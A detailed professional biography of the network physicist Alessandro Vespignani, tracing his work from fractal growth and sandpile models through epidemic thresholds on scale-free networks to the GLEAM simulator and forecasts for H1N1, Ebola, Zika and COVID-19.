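# Alessandro Vespignani: a professional biography, from physics in Rome to the Network Science Institute

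## Rome, Yale, Leiden, Trieste and Paris: from the physics of growth to epidemics on networks (1990 to 2004)

Alessandro Vespignani (born 1965) is an Italian-American physicist who studies how diseases, information and computer viruses spread through networks. He directs the Network Science Institute at Northeastern University in Boston, and his group has modeled outbreaks of influenza, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. He trained in the physics of how branching shapes grow and began studying epidemics in his mid-thirties.

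### Statistical physics and networks

Statistical physics derives the behavior of a large system from the interactions of its many parts. Nobody can follow every molecule in a pot of water, but their average behavior follows laws. That average behavior can also change abruptly, as when the water boils, which physicists call a phase transition. Much of the field is finding where a transition occurs and which details of the parts affect it.

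A network is a set of nodes (people, computers, airports) joined by links. The degree of a node, written $k$, is its number of links. The average degree is $\langle k \rangle$, and the average of the squared degrees is $\langle k^2 \rangle$, which a few very well-connected nodes can greatly increase. In a homogeneous network every node has roughly the average degree. In a scale-free network most nodes have few links and a few have very many, because the share of nodes with degree $k$ follows a power law, $P(k) \sim k^{-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 3$, nodes with twice the degree are eight times rarer. This decline is much slower than the exponential one in a homogeneous network, so a scale-free network can have hubs with hundreds or thousands of links.

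### Fractal growth in Rome and at Yale

Vespignani earned both his physics degrees at the University of Rome "La Sapienza", the first in 1990 and the doctorate in 1993, according to Harvard University's *Alessandro Vespignani*. Academic Tree's *Alessandro Vespignani*, an entry in a database of academic mentorship, lists the physicist Luciano Pietronero as his graduate mentor. In Northeastern University's *European Physical Society honors professor's groundbreaking contributions*, Vespignani said of Thomas Witten of the University of Chicago, with whom he later shared a prize, "I basically did my Ph.D. dissertation on some of his early work."

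The early work was almost certainly diffusion-limited aggregation, a growth model that Witten and Leonard Sander published in 1981. The model starts with one fixed particle. A second particle, released far away, wanders at random until it touches the first and sticks, and more particles follow one at a time. They form a thin, branching cluster, because most of them hit the outer tips before they can drift into the gaps. In a later review, Sander called the clusters tenuous and approximately self-similar, meaning that a magnified piece looks much like the whole, and said that a complete theory was still missing.

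A theory would have to predict the cluster's fractal dimension, the exponent $D$ in the rule that mass grows with radius as $R^D$. A line has $D = 1$ and a filled disk has $D = 2$; these clusters fall in between. Predicting $D$ is difficult because growth is irreversible, so the shape depends on its whole history. Vespignani worked on the fixed scale transformation, a method that Pietronero and two colleagues had proposed in 1988. *Fractal Growth with Quenched Disorder* explains that the method calculates how neighboring cells fill up at one scale by summing over possible growth histories, then extends the result to all scales because the growth rules look the same at each one. Staying at one scale lets the calculation include the changing surroundings of the growing region, which matter a great deal in Witten and Sander's model. Vespignani, Ayşe Erzan and Pietronero reviewed the approach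 at length in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 1995.

His first postdoctoral post was at Yale, where he worked with Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician who coined the word "fractal". *The Geometry of Dla* (Mandelbrot, Vespignani and Kaufman, 1995) lists all three at Yale's mathematics department. They asked whether DLA clusters are self-similar. For *Deviations from self-similarity in plane dla and the «infinite drift» scenario* (Mandelbrot, Kaufman and colleagues, 1995), Vespignani and four co-authors grew 50 clusters of a million particles each and tracked the maximum radius and various averages of the particles' distances from the seed. In a self-similar cluster all these lengths grow in proportion, but in these clusters they did not. The group concluded that the shape keeps drifting as the cluster grows, from a familiar five-armed form toward a tighter one with more arms.

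Six weeks after that paper appeared, a journal received *Finite-size effects in diffusion-limited aggregation*, in which Lam, one of the five, argued that very large clusters are self-similar after all and that the deviations come from simulating clusters that are too small. The argument continued after Vespignani left Yale. The later paper *Radial DLA* pictured a cluster of 100 million particles and still had "deviations from self-similarity" in its title.

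### Sandpiles, Leiden and Trieste

The other theme of the 1990s was self-organized criticality. Ordinary systems show fluctuations of every size only at a phase transition, which an experimenter reaches by tuning something like the temperature. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach this critical state without tuning. Their example was a model sandpile in which grains land on a grid and any site holding too many passes grains to its neighbors, producing avalanches of all sizes.

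Pietronero, Vespignani and Stefano Zapperi developed a theory for such models in 1994, according to *Renormalization group approach to an Abelian sandpile model on planar lattices*. They adapted the renormalization group, a technique for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales to find what stays the same. *Modified Renormalization Strategy for Sandpile Models* reports that their version could describe the critical state and indicate which sandpile models behave alike.

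By December 1996 Vespignani was at Leiden University in the Netherlands, his second postdoctoral post. *Order Parameter and Scaling Fields in Self-Organized Criticality*, which he wrote from Leiden with Zapperi, recast the sandpile as an ordinary phase transition with two control parameters. They found that the system becomes critical only in the limit where both go to zero. "Self-organized" criticality therefore involves a kind of tuning, hidden in the assumption that grains arrive extremely slowly. Their fuller version, *How self-organized criticality works*, extended the treatment to forest-fire models and tracked one main quantity, the density of "active" sites.

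That second paper, of September 1997, carries the address of the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, where Vespignani spent about five years. He belonged to its condensed matter group, according to *Alessandro Vespignani*, a biography from CABDyN, a complex-systems group at Oxford. The method he brought with him applied almost unchanged to epidemics. An active site becomes an infected node, and a sandpile that has stopped toppling becomes a population in which the disease has died out.

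### The epidemic threshold

Vespignani's best-known work started from a puzzle about computer viruses. In 2001, he and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, a physicist then at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, published a four-page letter, *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. It analyzed reports that the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* had collected between February 1996 and March 2000. The data covered 814 viruses of three types: file viruses, which infect programs; boot viruses, which lodge in the part of a disk that starts the computer; and macro viruses, which live in documents. For each type, they computed the share still circulating a given time after first appearing.

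Many computer viruses disappeared within two months. The rest had a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and 6 to 9 months for file viruses, even though antivirus software usually reached the market within days or weeks. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani noted a year later, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, that a typical surviving virus infected only about one computer in a thousand or fewer.

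The standard model of the time could not easily produce infections that were both persistent and rare. In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, a healthy node with an infected neighbor catches the infection at rate $\nu$. An infected node recovers at rate $\delta$ and can then be reinfected, as can a computer whose owner doesn't scan for viruses. Only the ratio $\lambda = \nu/\delta$ matters. In a homogeneous network, the infection dies out if $\lambda$ is below an epidemic threshold, $\lambda_c = 1/\langle k \rangle$. Above it, the infected share settles at $1 - \lambda_c/\lambda$. For that share to be one in a thousand, $\lambda$ must exceed the threshold by only a tenth of one percent, and hundreds of viruses written by unrelated programmers would all have to fall within that narrow range.

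Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed that the network was the cause. Many viruses traveled as e-mail attachments, and the Internet is scale-free. In the letter, they solved one scale-free model and simulated it. They then derived the general formula in *Immunization of complex networks* in July 2001.

Sort the nodes by degree, and let $\rho_k$ be the infected share among nodes with $k$ links. Choose the unit of time so that infected nodes recover at rate 1. A healthy node with $k$ links has $k$ chances of catching the infection, so

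$$\frac{d\rho_k}{dt} = -\rho_k + \lambda k (1-\rho_k)\,\Theta,$$

where $\Theta$ is the probability that a given link leads to an infected node. Once the infection reaches a steady level, the two terms cancel, and

$$\rho_k = \frac{\lambda k \Theta}{1+\lambda k \Theta}.$$

Better-connected nodes are therefore more likely to carry the infection. Next comes $\Theta$ itself. A node with 100 links sits at the end of 100 links, so a randomly chosen link leads to it a hundred times as often as to a node with one. Weighting each node by its degree and inserting the expression for $\rho_k$ gives

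$$\Theta = \frac{\lambda \Theta}{\langle k \rangle}\sum_k \frac{k^2 P(k)}{1+\lambda k \Theta}.$$

$\Theta = 0$, no infection, always solves this equation. Drawn as a curve against $\Theta$, the right-hand side starts at zero and flattens as it rises, so it can meet the left-hand side a second time only if its initial slope is greater than 1. That slope is $\lambda \langle k^2 \rangle / \langle k \rangle$. Setting it equal to 1 gives the threshold:

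$$\lambda_c = \frac{\langle k \rangle}{\langle k^2 \rangle}.$$

The inverse of the ratio, $\langle k^2 \rangle/\langle k \rangle$, is the average degree of the node you reach by following a random link. Infections travel along links, so their spread depends on this average rather than the ordinary average degree.

If every node in a network has 6 links, the threshold $\lambda_c$ is $6/36$, or about 0.167. If 99% of the nodes instead have 4 links and the other 1% have 204, the average degree is still 6, but $\langle k^2 \rangle$ rises from 36 to 432, of which the hubs contribute 416. The threshold drops by a factor of twelve, to $6/432$, or about 0.014. A random link now leads to a node with 72 links on average.

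As a scale-free network with $\gamma$ between 2 and 3 grows without limit, ever larger hubs appear. The average degree levels off but $\langle k^2 \rangle$ keeps increasing, so the threshold tends to zero and even a very weak infection can persist. The letter used a model with $\gamma = 3$, in which the infected share is roughly $2e^{-1/(m\lambda)}$, where $m$ is the smallest degree. With $m = 3$ (average degree 6) and $\lambda = 0.05$, less than a third of the threshold for a homogeneous network with the same average degree, about one node in 400 is infected. An infection can therefore persist at low prevalence without a finely tuned spreading rate. Simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes followed the predicted exponential form.

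In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated a homogeneous network with average degree 6 as a control and measured a threshold of 0.164, against the predicted 0.167. The model's mathematics was well supported, but its link to real viruses was weaker because nobody had mapped the network on which those 814 viruses spread. In the letter, the two physicists inferred the network's shape from the role of e-mail and the similar survival curves of the three types. They conceded in a footnote that the relevant network for boot viruses was probably one of friends exchanging floppy disks.

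The formula also shows how many nodes must be vaccinated to stop an infection. Immunizing a random fraction $g$ of nodes reduces the effective rate to $\lambda(1-g)$, so in an infinite scale-free network everyone must be immunized. In the example above, with $\lambda = 0.25$, random immunization has to reach a third of the nodes in the homogeneous network but 94% in the one with hubs. If the links are otherwise random, immunizing just the 1% of nodes with 204 links also stops the infection. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's own simulations at the same rate, immunizing roughly the best-connected 16% of a scale-free network eradicated the infection.

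### Finite networks and distant hubs

Epidemiologists already knew that uneven contacts lower the epidemic threshold. The new finding was that the threshold could vanish, though only in an infinite network, as Robert May and Alun Lloyd pointed out in 2001. A real network has a largest hub, so $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is finite and the threshold stays above zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated its size in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*. For $\gamma = 3$, it is about $2/(m \ln N)$ in a network of $N$ nodes. With $m = 3$, that is 0.048 for a million nodes and 0.032 for a billion, so the threshold falls toward zero very slowly as the network grows. The effect is stronger for $\gamma = 2.5$, where the threshold is already close to a tenth of the homogeneous value with only 10,000 nodes.

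The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) calls a vanishing threshold unrealistic for real networks because people have limited time to meet others. But it warns that, in practice, models that treat the network as homogeneous can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

A second qualification is that the derivation treats the states of neighboring nodes as independent, although a node that has just infected its neighbor is quite likely to catch the infection back. The derivation uses this approximation because a general solution is hardly achievable even for very simple processes, as Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2015) acknowledged in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, the published version of that review, which Vespignani co-authored.

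The error matters for $\gamma$ above 3, where $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is finite and the 2001 formula wrongly gives a positive threshold even in an infinite network. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2020) explained why the SIS threshold vanishes there too in *Cumulative Merging Percolation and the Epidemic Transition of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model*. Each hub sustains infection around it, and hubs reinfect one another even when only chains of poorly connected nodes lie between them. According to the paper, which includes simulations for $\gamma = 3.5$ and 4, the threshold falls slowly as the network grows, and more slowly for larger $\gamma$. The mechanism requires nodes that can catch the infection again, so it does not apply to diseases that leave lasting immunity.

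### The Internet, airports and Paris

Vespignani still gave ICTP as his address in May 2002. By November 2003 he was at the theoretical physics laboratory of Université Paris-Sud in Orsay, employed by the CNRS, France's national center for scientific research.

He also studied the structure of the Internet itself, on which the virus work had rested. In 2001 he published a paper with Pastor-Satorras and Alexei Vázquez on the Internet's structure and growth. It used a measure that network researchers widely adopted, the average degree of the neighbors of nodes with a given degree. This average rises with degree when hubs tend to link to other hubs, and falls when they link mostly to poorly connected nodes. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani collected this research in the book *Evolution and Structure of the Internet: A Statistical Physics Approach* (Cambridge University Press, 2004).

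This earlier work treated a link as either present or absent, so an air route with one small plane a week counted the same as London to New York. *The architecture of complex weighted networks* (2004), by Alain Barrat, Marc Barthélemy, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, gave each link a weight. Barrat worked in the same laboratory in Orsay, and Barthélemy at a center of the French atomic energy commission. The four studied two networks. One had 3,880 airports and 18,810 direct connections, weighted by the seats available in 2002. The other had 12,722 physicists, linked if they had written a paper together. The weight of each link depended on the number of joint papers, with each paper counting for less the more authors it had.

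They defined a node's strength as the sum of the weights of its links, which is the total number of seats for an airport and the number of papers for a physicist. Among physicists, strength grew in proportion to degree, as it did when the group shuffled the weights at random. Among airports, it grew as degree to the power 1.5. An airport with ten times as many connections therefore offers about 32 times as many seats, because its routes are busier as well as more numerous.

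Weighting routes by seats also showed that the large airports' traffic clearly went disproportionately to other large airports. This pattern was absent when only routes were counted, since airports with more than about ten connections then all had similar neighbors on average, whatever their size. *Characterization and Modeling of weighted networks*, by Barthélemy, Barrat and colleagues, followed in August 2004 with a growth model in which each new link shifts the weights of the links around it. Vespignani's address on that paper was still Orsay, but he moved that year to Indiana University, where he used airline data to simulate epidemics.

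## Indiana University: building a worldwide epidemic simulator (2004 to 2011)

Vespignani joined the School of Informatics at Indiana University in Bloomington in 2004. That autumn he talked to the student newspaper, the Indiana Daily Student, about why a physicist would study both computer viruses and human disease, for the article *Exploring the intrinsic nature of networking*. Living things took millions of years to evolve and the Internet took about thirty to build, he said, yet "the network somehow prefers to be in a certain form". He also said that he and his colleagues had each started out in one discipline, and that he hoped to produce a student who would "really be something different than us", with broad experience in several fields.

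In one of his first projects, he and Katy Börner, of the university's library and information science school, studied how research grants are distributed among institutions. They were beginning to find that money spreads rather like flu, through well-connected people. An eminent professor attracts funding because many people read his papers, much as a receptionist passes on an infection because she meets many visitors. Money was harder to analyze, since a whole research group can play the same role as a well-connected person. He and Indiana's Biocomplexity Institute were also starting to model how proteins interact in human cells. With Alessandro Flammini, another Indiana professor, he began comparing air traffic with outbreaks of SARS, the respiratory disease that had spread from China to other countries in 2003.

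Air travel and disease became his main subject at Indiana. By July 2009 he was the James H. Rudy Professor of Informatics and directed the Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research, according to a university release, *Technology on way to forecasting humanity's needs* (2009). He was the center's founding director and an associate director of its parent, the Pervasive Technology Institute, according to his Northeastern University profile.

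### Vittoria Colizza and the airline models

Vittoria Colizza came to Bloomington in 2004 as a postdoctoral researcher in Vespignani's group. She had studied physics at La Sapienza, as he had, and had just finished a doctorate in Trieste. In 2006 she and Vespignani, with Barrat and Barthélemy, published a model of how epidemics spread through the world's airline network. In 2007 the four applied the approach to SARS and, with the French epidemiologist Alain-Jacques Valleron, to pandemic influenza and ways of containing it.

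These were metapopulation models, which divide the world into local populations connected by travel. Leonid Rvachev and Ira Longini had already published one for influenza in 1985. Vespignani's group included thousands of airports, while most earlier versions had between 52 and 500.

Colizza started her own laboratory at the ISI Foundation in Turin in 2007 with a grant from the European Research Council, and kept working with Vespignani. In 2011 she moved to INSERM, France's national institute for health research, where she became a research director and later modeled COVID-19 in France. In 2017 she won the Erdős–Rényi Prize, a network science award, for her work on epidemics.

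Barrat, Barthélemy and Vespignani also wrote a textbook, *Dynamical Processes on Complex Networks* (Cambridge University Press, 2008). It covers epidemics alongside other processes such as breakdowns, traffic and the spread of opinions. The publisher had reprinted it four times by 2012 and brought out a paperback in 2013. A graduate program at Indiana University calls Vespignani's books classics of the field.

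### How GLEAM works

The airline models left out people's most frequent trips, their daily commutes. GLEAM, the Global Epidemic and Mobility model, added them. *Multiscale mobility networks and the large scale spreading of infectious diseases* (Balcan, Colizza and colleagues, 2009) described its design. Duygu Balcan worked with Vespignani in Bloomington.

GLEAM starts from a population map that divides the Earth into cells a quarter of a degree wide, or about 28 kilometers at the equator. It assigns each cell to the nearest airport in the same country, if that airport is within 200 kilometers. This produces 3,362 local populations in 220 countries, each centered on an airport.

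Flights connect these populations. If $\omega_{j\ell}$ passengers fly from city $j$ to city $\ell$ each day, and $N_j$ people live in $j$, then each resident who is able to travel makes the trip with daily probability $\omega_{j\ell}/N_j$. For example, if a city of one million sends 500 passengers a day to another city, each of these residents has a 1 in 2,000 chance of going on a given day. If 100 infected residents are still well enough to fly, the chance that at least one of them does so that day is about 5%, so the infection might arrive the next day or two months later.

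For commuting there was no worldwide database, so the group collected figures from 29 countries and fitted a formula to more than 10,000 flows. For places up to 300 kilometers apart, the number of commuters from $i$ to $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = C\,N_i^{0.46}\,N_j^{0.64}\,e^{-d_{ij}/82},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance in kilometers and $C$ is a constant. Doubling the population of the destination raises the flow by about 56%, and every extra 57 kilometers halves it. Commuters are away for only about a third of a day, too short for a simulation that advances one day at a time. GLEAM therefore doesn't move them individually. It calculates how many visitors each place has on average and adjusts the risk of infection to include contacts with them.

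Within each population, a susceptible person who catches the infection is at first latent (infected but not yet contagious), then becomes infectious, and finally recovers with immunity. In the 2009 paper's influenza example, the latent stage lasts 1.9 days on average and the infectious stage 3 days. A third of infected people never develop symptoms and are half as contagious as the rest. Half of those with symptoms stop traveling. The basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is the average number of people one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible.

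GLEAM assumes that everyone in a local population is equally likely to meet everyone else, and it does not model households, schools or workplaces. Vespignani's work on the epidemic threshold had shown this kind of simplification to be risky. GLEAM does account for unevenness in the travel between cities.

Chance determines who flies, who catches the infection and who recovers on each simulated day, so no two runs are the same. When Balcan and colleagues simulated an influenza outbreak with $R_0 = 1.9$ starting in Hanoi, it died out there in about 40% of runs and reached more than 100 countries in the other 60%. Because a single run is a poor forecast, the group runs the model thousands of times and reports the median outcome and the range that contains 95% of the runs.

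### What commuting adds

The Hanoi example was designed to show how much commuting matters. On average, commuting flows are about ten times as large as airline flows, but adding commuting to the simulation hardly changed the size or timing of the worldwide pandemic. Both kinds of travel matter mainly at the start of each local outbreak. After that, residents infect one another far more often than visitors infect them.

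Adding commuting to the simulation clearly changed how an epidemic spread locally. When the simulation included only flights, a town near a major airport but without frequent flights to it could escape infection for a long time, until the disease arrived through a roundabout series of flights. With commuting, the infection spread outward from the hub, and around Boston the gap between the epidemic peaks in neighboring cities shrank by more than a month. Vespignani said in Scientific American's *Spread globally, infect locally* that long-range links carry an epidemic from Mexico to Australia or Canada, and then "these epidemics spread locally like a wave".

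So a forecaster interested only in whole countries could leave commuting out, while one advising a city could not.

### The first swine flu projections

A new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, emerged in Mexico in early 2009. By April 28 the United States had reported 40 cases. Vespignani said in Newswise's *MODEL IS OPTIMISTIC* that models at Indiana and Northwestern universities projected about 1,000 US cases within three weeks. He called this a worst-case scenario and expected the outlook to improve within days.

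The projection was far too low. By May 15 laboratories had confirmed 7,415 US cases, according to *model behavior* (2009), a post on a flu blog, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated the true number at more than 100,000. A New York Times article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Black Swine* (2009), reported that the two teams had projected only 2,000 to 2,500 cases by the end of May. Vespignani said he had been misquoted or misunderstood and had projected just over 9,000, still less than a tenth of the CDC's estimate.

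Dirk Brockmann, who led the Northwestern team, blamed the Mexican case numbers his team had put into its model, which he said were "orders of magnitude lower" than they should have been.

### The autumn forecast

Vespignani's group based its next forecast on different data: the date of the first case in each newly affected country. Nobody knew how many people in Mexico had the virus, but border checks and heightened surveillance made these dates fairly reliable. The dates also reflect transmission, because the faster an epidemic grows in Mexico, the sooner an infected traveler leaves.

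Balcan, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Seasonal transmission potential and activity peaks of the new influenza A(H1N1)*, started the simulated outbreak near La Gloria, Mexico, on February 18. For each candidate value of $R_0$ they ran GLEAM 2,000 times and recorded when the first case with symptoms appeared in each of 12 countries that had caught the virus directly from Mexico. This gave the probability $P_i(t)$ of a first case in country $i$ on day $t$. They then looked for the $R_0$ that made the actual dates $t_i^*$ most likely, by maximizing the product

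$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{12} P_i(t_i^*).$$

The best value was 1.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.64 to 1.88.

They also needed to know how much the northern summer would slow the virus. From first-case dates in 93 countries up to June 18, they estimated that transmission at its summer low was 60 to 70% of the level in the tropics. In July, each case in the northern hemisphere would still infect between 1.05 and 1.24 others, so the epidemic would still be growing when autumn began. The whole analysis took a million simulated pandemics, which the group ran on Indiana's Big Red supercomputer. A single processor would have needed nearly four years.

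The forecast, published on September 10, 2009, put the peak between September 25 and November 9 in North America and between October 14 and November 21 in Western Europe. Influenza in the northern hemisphere usually peaks between January and March. With a peak this early, mass vaccination would come too late to do much to reduce transmission, because it was unlikely to begin before mid-October. Balcan and colleagues recommended vaccinating high-risk groups and essential workers first. They calculated that promptly treating 30% of people with symptoms with antiviral drugs could delay the peak by about four weeks in countries with large enough stockpiles.

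### How the forecast turned out

Three years later, Vespignani, Colizza and seven colleagues compared the forecast with surveillance data from 48 countries. They found that the peak had fallen within the predicted range in 87% of the countries and had missed it by at most two weeks in the other six (Tizzoni, Bajardi and colleagues, 2012, *Real-time numerical forecast of global epidemic spreading*).

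The ranges were wide, more than six weeks for the United States, so landing inside one was not a very demanding test. The group also compared the most likely peak week with the actual one. The median error was zero, with half the countries within two weeks and 95% within four. That isn't precise enough to schedule hospital staff, but anyone relying on the usual flu calendar would have expected the peak about three months too late. The result depended on the estimate of summer transmission. When the group reran the model with the much stronger summer slowdown typical of seasonal flu, the predicted peak moved to the beginning of 2010 in almost every northern country.

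The model was less accurate in predicting how many people would fall ill. Its figures were higher than those from blood surveys and several national surveillance systems, but close to US estimates once the group added vaccination and assumed that a smaller share of cases had symptoms. Tizzoni and colleagues gave two main reasons. The model assumed that people mix equally within each city, which makes outbreaks too large, as an earlier comparison with a more detailed model of Italy had shown. The forecast also assumed that nobody was immune, but about a third of people over 60 turned out to have some protection from earlier strains. Neither assumption had much effect on the predicted timing.

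Local events could shift the peak too. In France, a two-week school break interrupted the rise in cases, which may explain why the peak came about two weeks later than predicted. (Confusingly, the same paper elsewhere lists France among the countries with an early peak.)

The forecast depended heavily on complete travel data. The group ran it again with only the 500 busiest airports and no commuting, which left 126 of the 220 countries in the model. Those airports handle about 80% of the world's air traffic, but the predicted peaks typically moved by about three weeks, and in Paris and Atlanta they came 20 to 45 days earlier.

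Cutting travel would have done little to slow the epidemic. Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40% in May 2009, which delayed the first case in other countries by less than three days on average. Even a 90% cut would have delayed it by less than 20 days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes about six months.

In *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics*, Wang and Wu (2018) developed a mathematical method that could use public data to estimate how fast the 2009 pandemic virus spread. The method needed very little computation, so a million simulations may not have been necessary for that estimate. They still described simulations based on air travel as the main tool for studying global spread in recent decades. Researchers continue to build models that combine flights and commuting, as Pandey, Zhong and Rennert (2025) did for COVID-19, influenza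 and another respiratory virus in *Mobility-informed metapopulation models predict the spatio-temporal spread of respiratory epidemics across scales*.

### Forecasting people

In July 2009, between the failed spring projections and the autumn forecast, Vespignani published an essay in *Science* on predicting "techno-social systems", his term for infrastructure whose behavior depends on the people who use it. Indiana's release compared his goal to forecasting the path of a hurricane. Epidemics are difficult to predict because people react to them. Vespignani wrote that models would need to include how people perceive risk and change their behavior, and that researchers had little large-scale data on how societies respond in a crisis. GLEAM could represent such changes only crudely, for example by lowering the reproduction number in Mexico while the country's control measures were in force.

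In July 2010 the group released GLEAMviz, a public version of GLEAM with a graphical interface. Users could define a disease, choose where it started and send the simulation to the group's server, which returned maps and charts. Vespignani left for Northeastern University in 2011 and later used GLEAM to study Ebola, Zika and COVID-19.

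## Northeastern University: the Network Science Institute and epidemic forecasting (2011 to 2026)

Vespignani moved to Northeastern in 2011, although an older encyclopedia entry gives the year as 2010. He is the Sternberg Family Distinguished University Professor there, with joint appointments in science, computing and health sciences. He also directs the Laboratory for the Modeling of Biological and Socio-Technical Systems.

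The group's name echoes the term from his 2009 essay, and his university profile lists techno-social systems as his research focus. Air travel, for example, depends on aircraft, airports and booking systems. But during an epidemic, passengers cancel trips and governments close borders, which soon changes the network through which the disease spreads.

### The Network Science Institute

The physicist Albert-László Barabási came to Northeastern in 2007, four years before Vespignani. In 1999, at the University of Notre Dame, he and his doctoral student Réka Albert had introduced scale-free networks and a model of their growth in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used that model in their 2001 letter on computer viruses. At Northeastern, Barabási directed the Center for Complex Network Research, and the university started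 the country's first doctoral program in network science.

The Network Science Institute (NetSI) opened in Boston on November 4, 2015, with Vespignani as director. According to Northeastern Global News' *World-renowned scholars launch Northeastern's Network Science Institute* (2015), it aimed to find new ways to measure, model and predict interactions in social, physical, biological and technological systems, and to develop interventions to improve people's health and security. Researchers presented posters that evening on the Ebola epidemic, the "science of success" and the use of Twitter to gauge public opinion. Vespignani compared the institute to a particle accelerator in which ideas from different disciplines collide. Barabási said the university had built up the field the way successful networks grow, one node at a time. The researchers it had brought together included David Lazer,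 a political scientist who later worked with Vespignani on outbreak forecasting.

NetSI added hubs in London and in Portland, Maine, in 2022. By May 2026, it had more than 120 researchers and had made its first hire for a planned group in Charlotte, North Carolina. These details come from *Network science research expands to four cities on two continents*, published by the university's own news site, Northeastern Global News. The London hub may instead date from 2023, because an undated announcement on the same site, *Network Science Institute expansion to London creates new European hub*, describes a kickoff meeting in July and new faculty who could start teaching in the fall of 2024.

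The hubs give researchers access to different data and partners. Researchers in London are closer to the UK Biobank, which holds biological information on half a million people. In Portland, the institute works with Maine's health department and the state's largest healthcare provider, and through them with rural communities that public health research often leaves out.

In June 2026 Northeastern hosted NetSci, the main network science conference, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Barabási and Albert gave a keynote on how the field began (Northeastern Global News, *Networks are everywhere. These experts helped make them a science*, 2026). Journals had repeatedly rejected Barabási's early network papers. Reviewers asked why anyone should care about his ideas, but didn't dispute them.

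### Ebola and Zika

At Northeastern, Vespignani began to publish regularly with two biostatisticians, Ira Longini of the University of Florida and Elizabeth Halloran of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center and the University of Washington in Seattle. Longini's 1985 influenza model with Rvachev was a forerunner of GLEAM.

Both worked on a study of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, led by Stefano Merler of the Bruno Kessler Foundation in Trento, Italy. In *Spatiotemporal spread of the 2014 outbreak of Ebola virus disease in Liberia*, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2015) simulated every household in the country, as well as its hospitals and funerals. They fitted the model to deaths reported up to August 16, 2014. They estimated that 38% of infections had occurred in hospitals, 31% within households and 9% at funerals. Most of the rest were among relatives living elsewhere. Infections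 in hospitals alone could explain the spread across the country, because Ebola patients mixed there with other patients from a wide area.

The group then simulated the epidemic in Liberia with and without control measures. Without any, the simulations produced about 36,800 cases by January 1, 2015. Ebola treatment units lowered the figure to 21,500, and adding safe burials lowered it to 11,800. If half of affected households also received protection kits, it fell to 6,200. By mid-November, health authorities had recorded 7,069 cases.

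These are averages of very uncertain projections. For treatment units and safe burials combined, the 95% interval ran from about 2,400 to 61,000 cases. Part of the treatment units' estimated benefit also came from the group's assumption that patients inside them could infect only health workers, and very rarely. The estimated hospital share of infections was no more certain, since it would be 17.5%, less than half the main estimate, if half of the deaths in the general population had gone unreported.

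In *Spread of Zika virus in the Americas* (2017), Zhang, Sun and colleagues added temperature, mosquito density and socioeconomic data to the worldwide simulations. They estimated that the virus reached Brazil between August 2013 and April 2014 (90% interval). These dates made it unlikely, though still possible, that the virus had arrived with visitors to the soccer World Cup in June 2014, an earlier suspicion noted in the Network Science Institute's *Tracking the arrival and spread of Zika* (2017). The team, which again included Longini and Halloran, also projected how many women would catch the virus in the first three months of pregnancy and how many babies would have microcephaly, an abnormally small head.

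### What the Wuhan travel ban achieved

On January 23, 2020, China stopped travel in and out of Wuhan, where COVID-19 had emerged. Six weeks later, *Science* published *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020), which estimated what the ban had achieved. Its first author, Matteo Chinazzi, worked in Vespignani's laboratory. He and his colleagues used GLEAM and, as in the 2009 flu forecast, worked backward from the cases that travelers had carried abroad.

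They started each simulated epidemic in Wuhan between November 15 and December 1, 2019, with 40 people who had caught the virus from animals. They then looked for the values of $R_0$ that best reproduced the cases found in other countries, allowing that those countries might have detected as few as 40% of infected arrivals. The average $R_0$ was 2.57, with a 90% interval of 2.37 to 2.78, and infections doubled about every 4.2 days.

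The Wuhan travel ban came too late to contain the virus. In the simulations, the median was about 118,000 infections in Wuhan and 7,500 in the rest of mainland China by January 22. The ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in the country by only about three days.

The effect abroad was larger at first. Before the ban, about 86% of exported cases came from Wuhan, and in early February the ban reduced cases exported from mainland China by 77%. But outbreaks in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities kept growing, and within two or three weeks exports were rising again.

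Other countries and 59 airlines also began limiting travel to and from China in early February. Nobody knew exactly how much traffic this removed, so Chinazzi and his co-authors simulated cuts of 40% and 90%. The gain from either was temporary. At a doubling time of 4.2 days, infections multiply in two weeks by

$$2^{14/4.2} \approx 10,$$

which is enough to cancel a 90% cut in travel.

If transmission within China stayed the same, other countries would detect 170 imported cases a day by March 1 with the 40% travel cut and 35 with the 90% cut. If measures such as isolating the sick also lowered transmission by a quarter, the figures would fall to 26 and 5. The 40% cut combined with lower transmission would therefore be more effective than the 90% cut alone. Chinazzi and colleagues concluded that travel restrictions would have modest effects and that reducing transmission would help most.

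They checked the model against data they had not used to fit it. Exported cases after January 23 were consistent with a scenario in which China had halved transmission. The projected number of infections in each Chinese province correlated well with reported cases (0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation), although the totals implied that China was detecting only about one infection in four.

The group listed several limits of the study. Some of the values it used came from SARS and MERS, two related diseases. The model ignored age differences and gave everyone living near an airport the same chance of traveling. The group had no reliable data on the screening of passengers leaving Wuhan, and it assumed that travel restrictions would last until the end of June, which might not be feasible. Nobody yet knew the average time between one infection and the next, but values from 6 to 11 days gave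 consistent results, because the number of cases exported early on depends mainly on how fast the epidemic grows.

### Undetected spread in Europe and the United States

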